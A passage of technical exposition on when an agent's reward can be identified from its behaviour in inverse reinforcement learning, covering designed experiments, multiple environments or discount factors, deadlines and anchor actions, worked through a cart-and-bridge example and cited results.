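1. Put the states in pairs and let the agent either stay in its current state or switch to the other one in the pair. Each choice shows which state has the higher reward. One experiment tests all the pairs and eliminates half of the candidates for the best state. Repeating this finds the best state, and a similar knockout finds the worst.
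2. Make the best and worst states impossible to leave. In every other state, offer a choice between staying for ever and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and otherwise to the best. Halve the range of possible values for α after each choice, until it is close to the point of indifference.

The second stage measures rewards in the same way that the lotteries measured the road's utility of 0.813. It measures all the states at once, so the number of experiments grows only logarithmically with the number of states and the precision. For 1,000 states and an accuracy of 0.01, about 27 experiments are enough.

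Few experimenters have this much control. For those who must choose from a fixed list of environments, Amin and Singh suggest picking the one that is guaranteed to rule out the most candidate rewards, observing the agent there, and repeating. They prove that this needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible strategy. In a test on 10 × 10 mazes with rewards of up to 10, the best method that used a single maze had an average largest error of more than 5 in its estimates of the squares' rewards.

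If the agent is noisy, two environments can be enough, even for an action reward. Suppose an observer watches one cart with γ = 0.9 and another with γ = 0.5. Let b be the average reward for the bridge, x the reward for setting out by road and y the reward for the last stretch. The observer learns from the first cart's noisy choices that b − x − 0.9y = −0.4, and from the second's that b − x − 0.5y = 2. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.4y = 2.4, so y = 6 and b − x = 5. Only a constant shared by b and x remains unknown, and it doesn't affect any choice. The observer would therefore predict the right route after the landslide.

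Cao and colleagues prove the general result. If two agents share an action reward but have different dynamics or discount factors, their behaviour determines the reward up to a constant, provided that the two environments differ enough. The condition is that the equations

v(s) − γ₁ Σ_{s'} P₁(s'|s,a) v(s') = w(s) − γ₂ Σ_{s'} P₂(s'|s,a) w(s')

have no solution in which both v and w vary between states.

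Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this condition into one that a computer can easily check. With n states, the equations have 2n unknowns, and their coefficient matrix must have rank 2n − 1. In 100 random examples with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always 35, as required. They also recovered the reward in a grid world with 100 squares by observing two agents whose moves had different probabilities of going astray. They could still recover it there when the agents differed only in their discount factor.

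But if the true reward depends on the next state, the two environments may not share an action reward. The noisy cart's behaviour shows that the bridge is 0.4 worse than the road before the repair and 4.1 better afterwards, so no single action reward for the bridge fits both. This mismatch is useful because it gives the observer a reason to try a transition reward. The difference of 4.5 must then equal 0.15(x − y), where x and y are again the rewards for a safe and a failed crossing, so x − y = 30. With this value, the observer can predict the cart's choice for any success rate.

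### When full identification is impossible or unnecessary

Some rewards remain ambiguous no matter how many agents the observer watches. Rolland and colleagues prove that this always happens if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of the agent's actions and of the rest of the state. For example, if a cart runs forever, rain could lower all its rewards by 5 without changing any of its choices.

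For the same reason, this ambiguity may do no harm. Rolland and colleagues show that rewards learned in two environments will work in a third if and only if watching an agent there couldn't narrow down the reward further. They tested this in a grid world where a random wind pushes the agent. Observing more than four agents, each with a different distribution of wind, added no information. The recovered reward was clearly different from the true one, but it led to the optimal policy under a new distribution. In a model of a company's investments, the reward was also ambiguous until the researchers assumed it was a weighted sum of three known quantities, such as sales. The weights were then fully identifiable.

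A deadline can replace the second environment. Just before the deadline, an agent's choices depend only on the next reward and any known final reward, while its earlier choices also depend on later rewards. Comparing its choices at different times can therefore separate immediate from future rewards. Cao and colleagues show that for deterministic dynamics, if the agent can stay in its starting state and reach every other state within d steps, a deadline of d + 1 steps is enough to identify, up to a constant, an action reward that does not change over time.

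Economists often fix the reward of one action in every state instead. Kang describes this approach, which comes from Magnac and Thesmar (2002), and the lecture note calls the chosen action an anchor action. The fixed rewards supply exactly the numbers that a noisy policy leaves undetermined, but the recovered rewards are correct only if the fixed ones are. If the observer sets the rewards for both steps of the road to 0 for convenience, the bridge gets a reward of −0.4. The recovered rewards are then the same advantages that sent the cart into the dead end after the landslide. With the correct rewards of −1 and 6, the observer would have recovered the bridge's average of 4.

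Comparisons of complete trips distinguish a safe crossing from a failed one, so they give the right answer for any success rate, but they don't show how the road's return divides between its two steps. The table compares the options for a noisy cart, assuming that the observer knows β and allows for transition rewards.

| Data | Bridge's success rate changes | Last stretch of road closes |
|---|---|---|
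| Behaviour in the old environment | Can be wrong | Can be wrong |
| The same, with the road's two rewards known | Can be wrong | Right |
| Behaviour with γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.5 | Can be wrong | Right |
| Behaviour with success rates of 0.8 and 0.95 | Right | Can be wrong |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trips | Right | Can be wrong |

With limited data, the environments also need to differ widely. Suppose the observer's estimate of how much the bridge improved is off by 0.03. If the success rate rose from 0.8 to 0.95, the estimated gap between a safe and a failed crossing is off by 0.03/0.15 = 0.2. If it rose only to 0.81, the error is 0.03/0.01 = 3. Rolland and colleagues give a version of their rank test that allows for errors in the estimated dynamics, since even a tiny error can make a matrix appear to have full rank when it doesn't.
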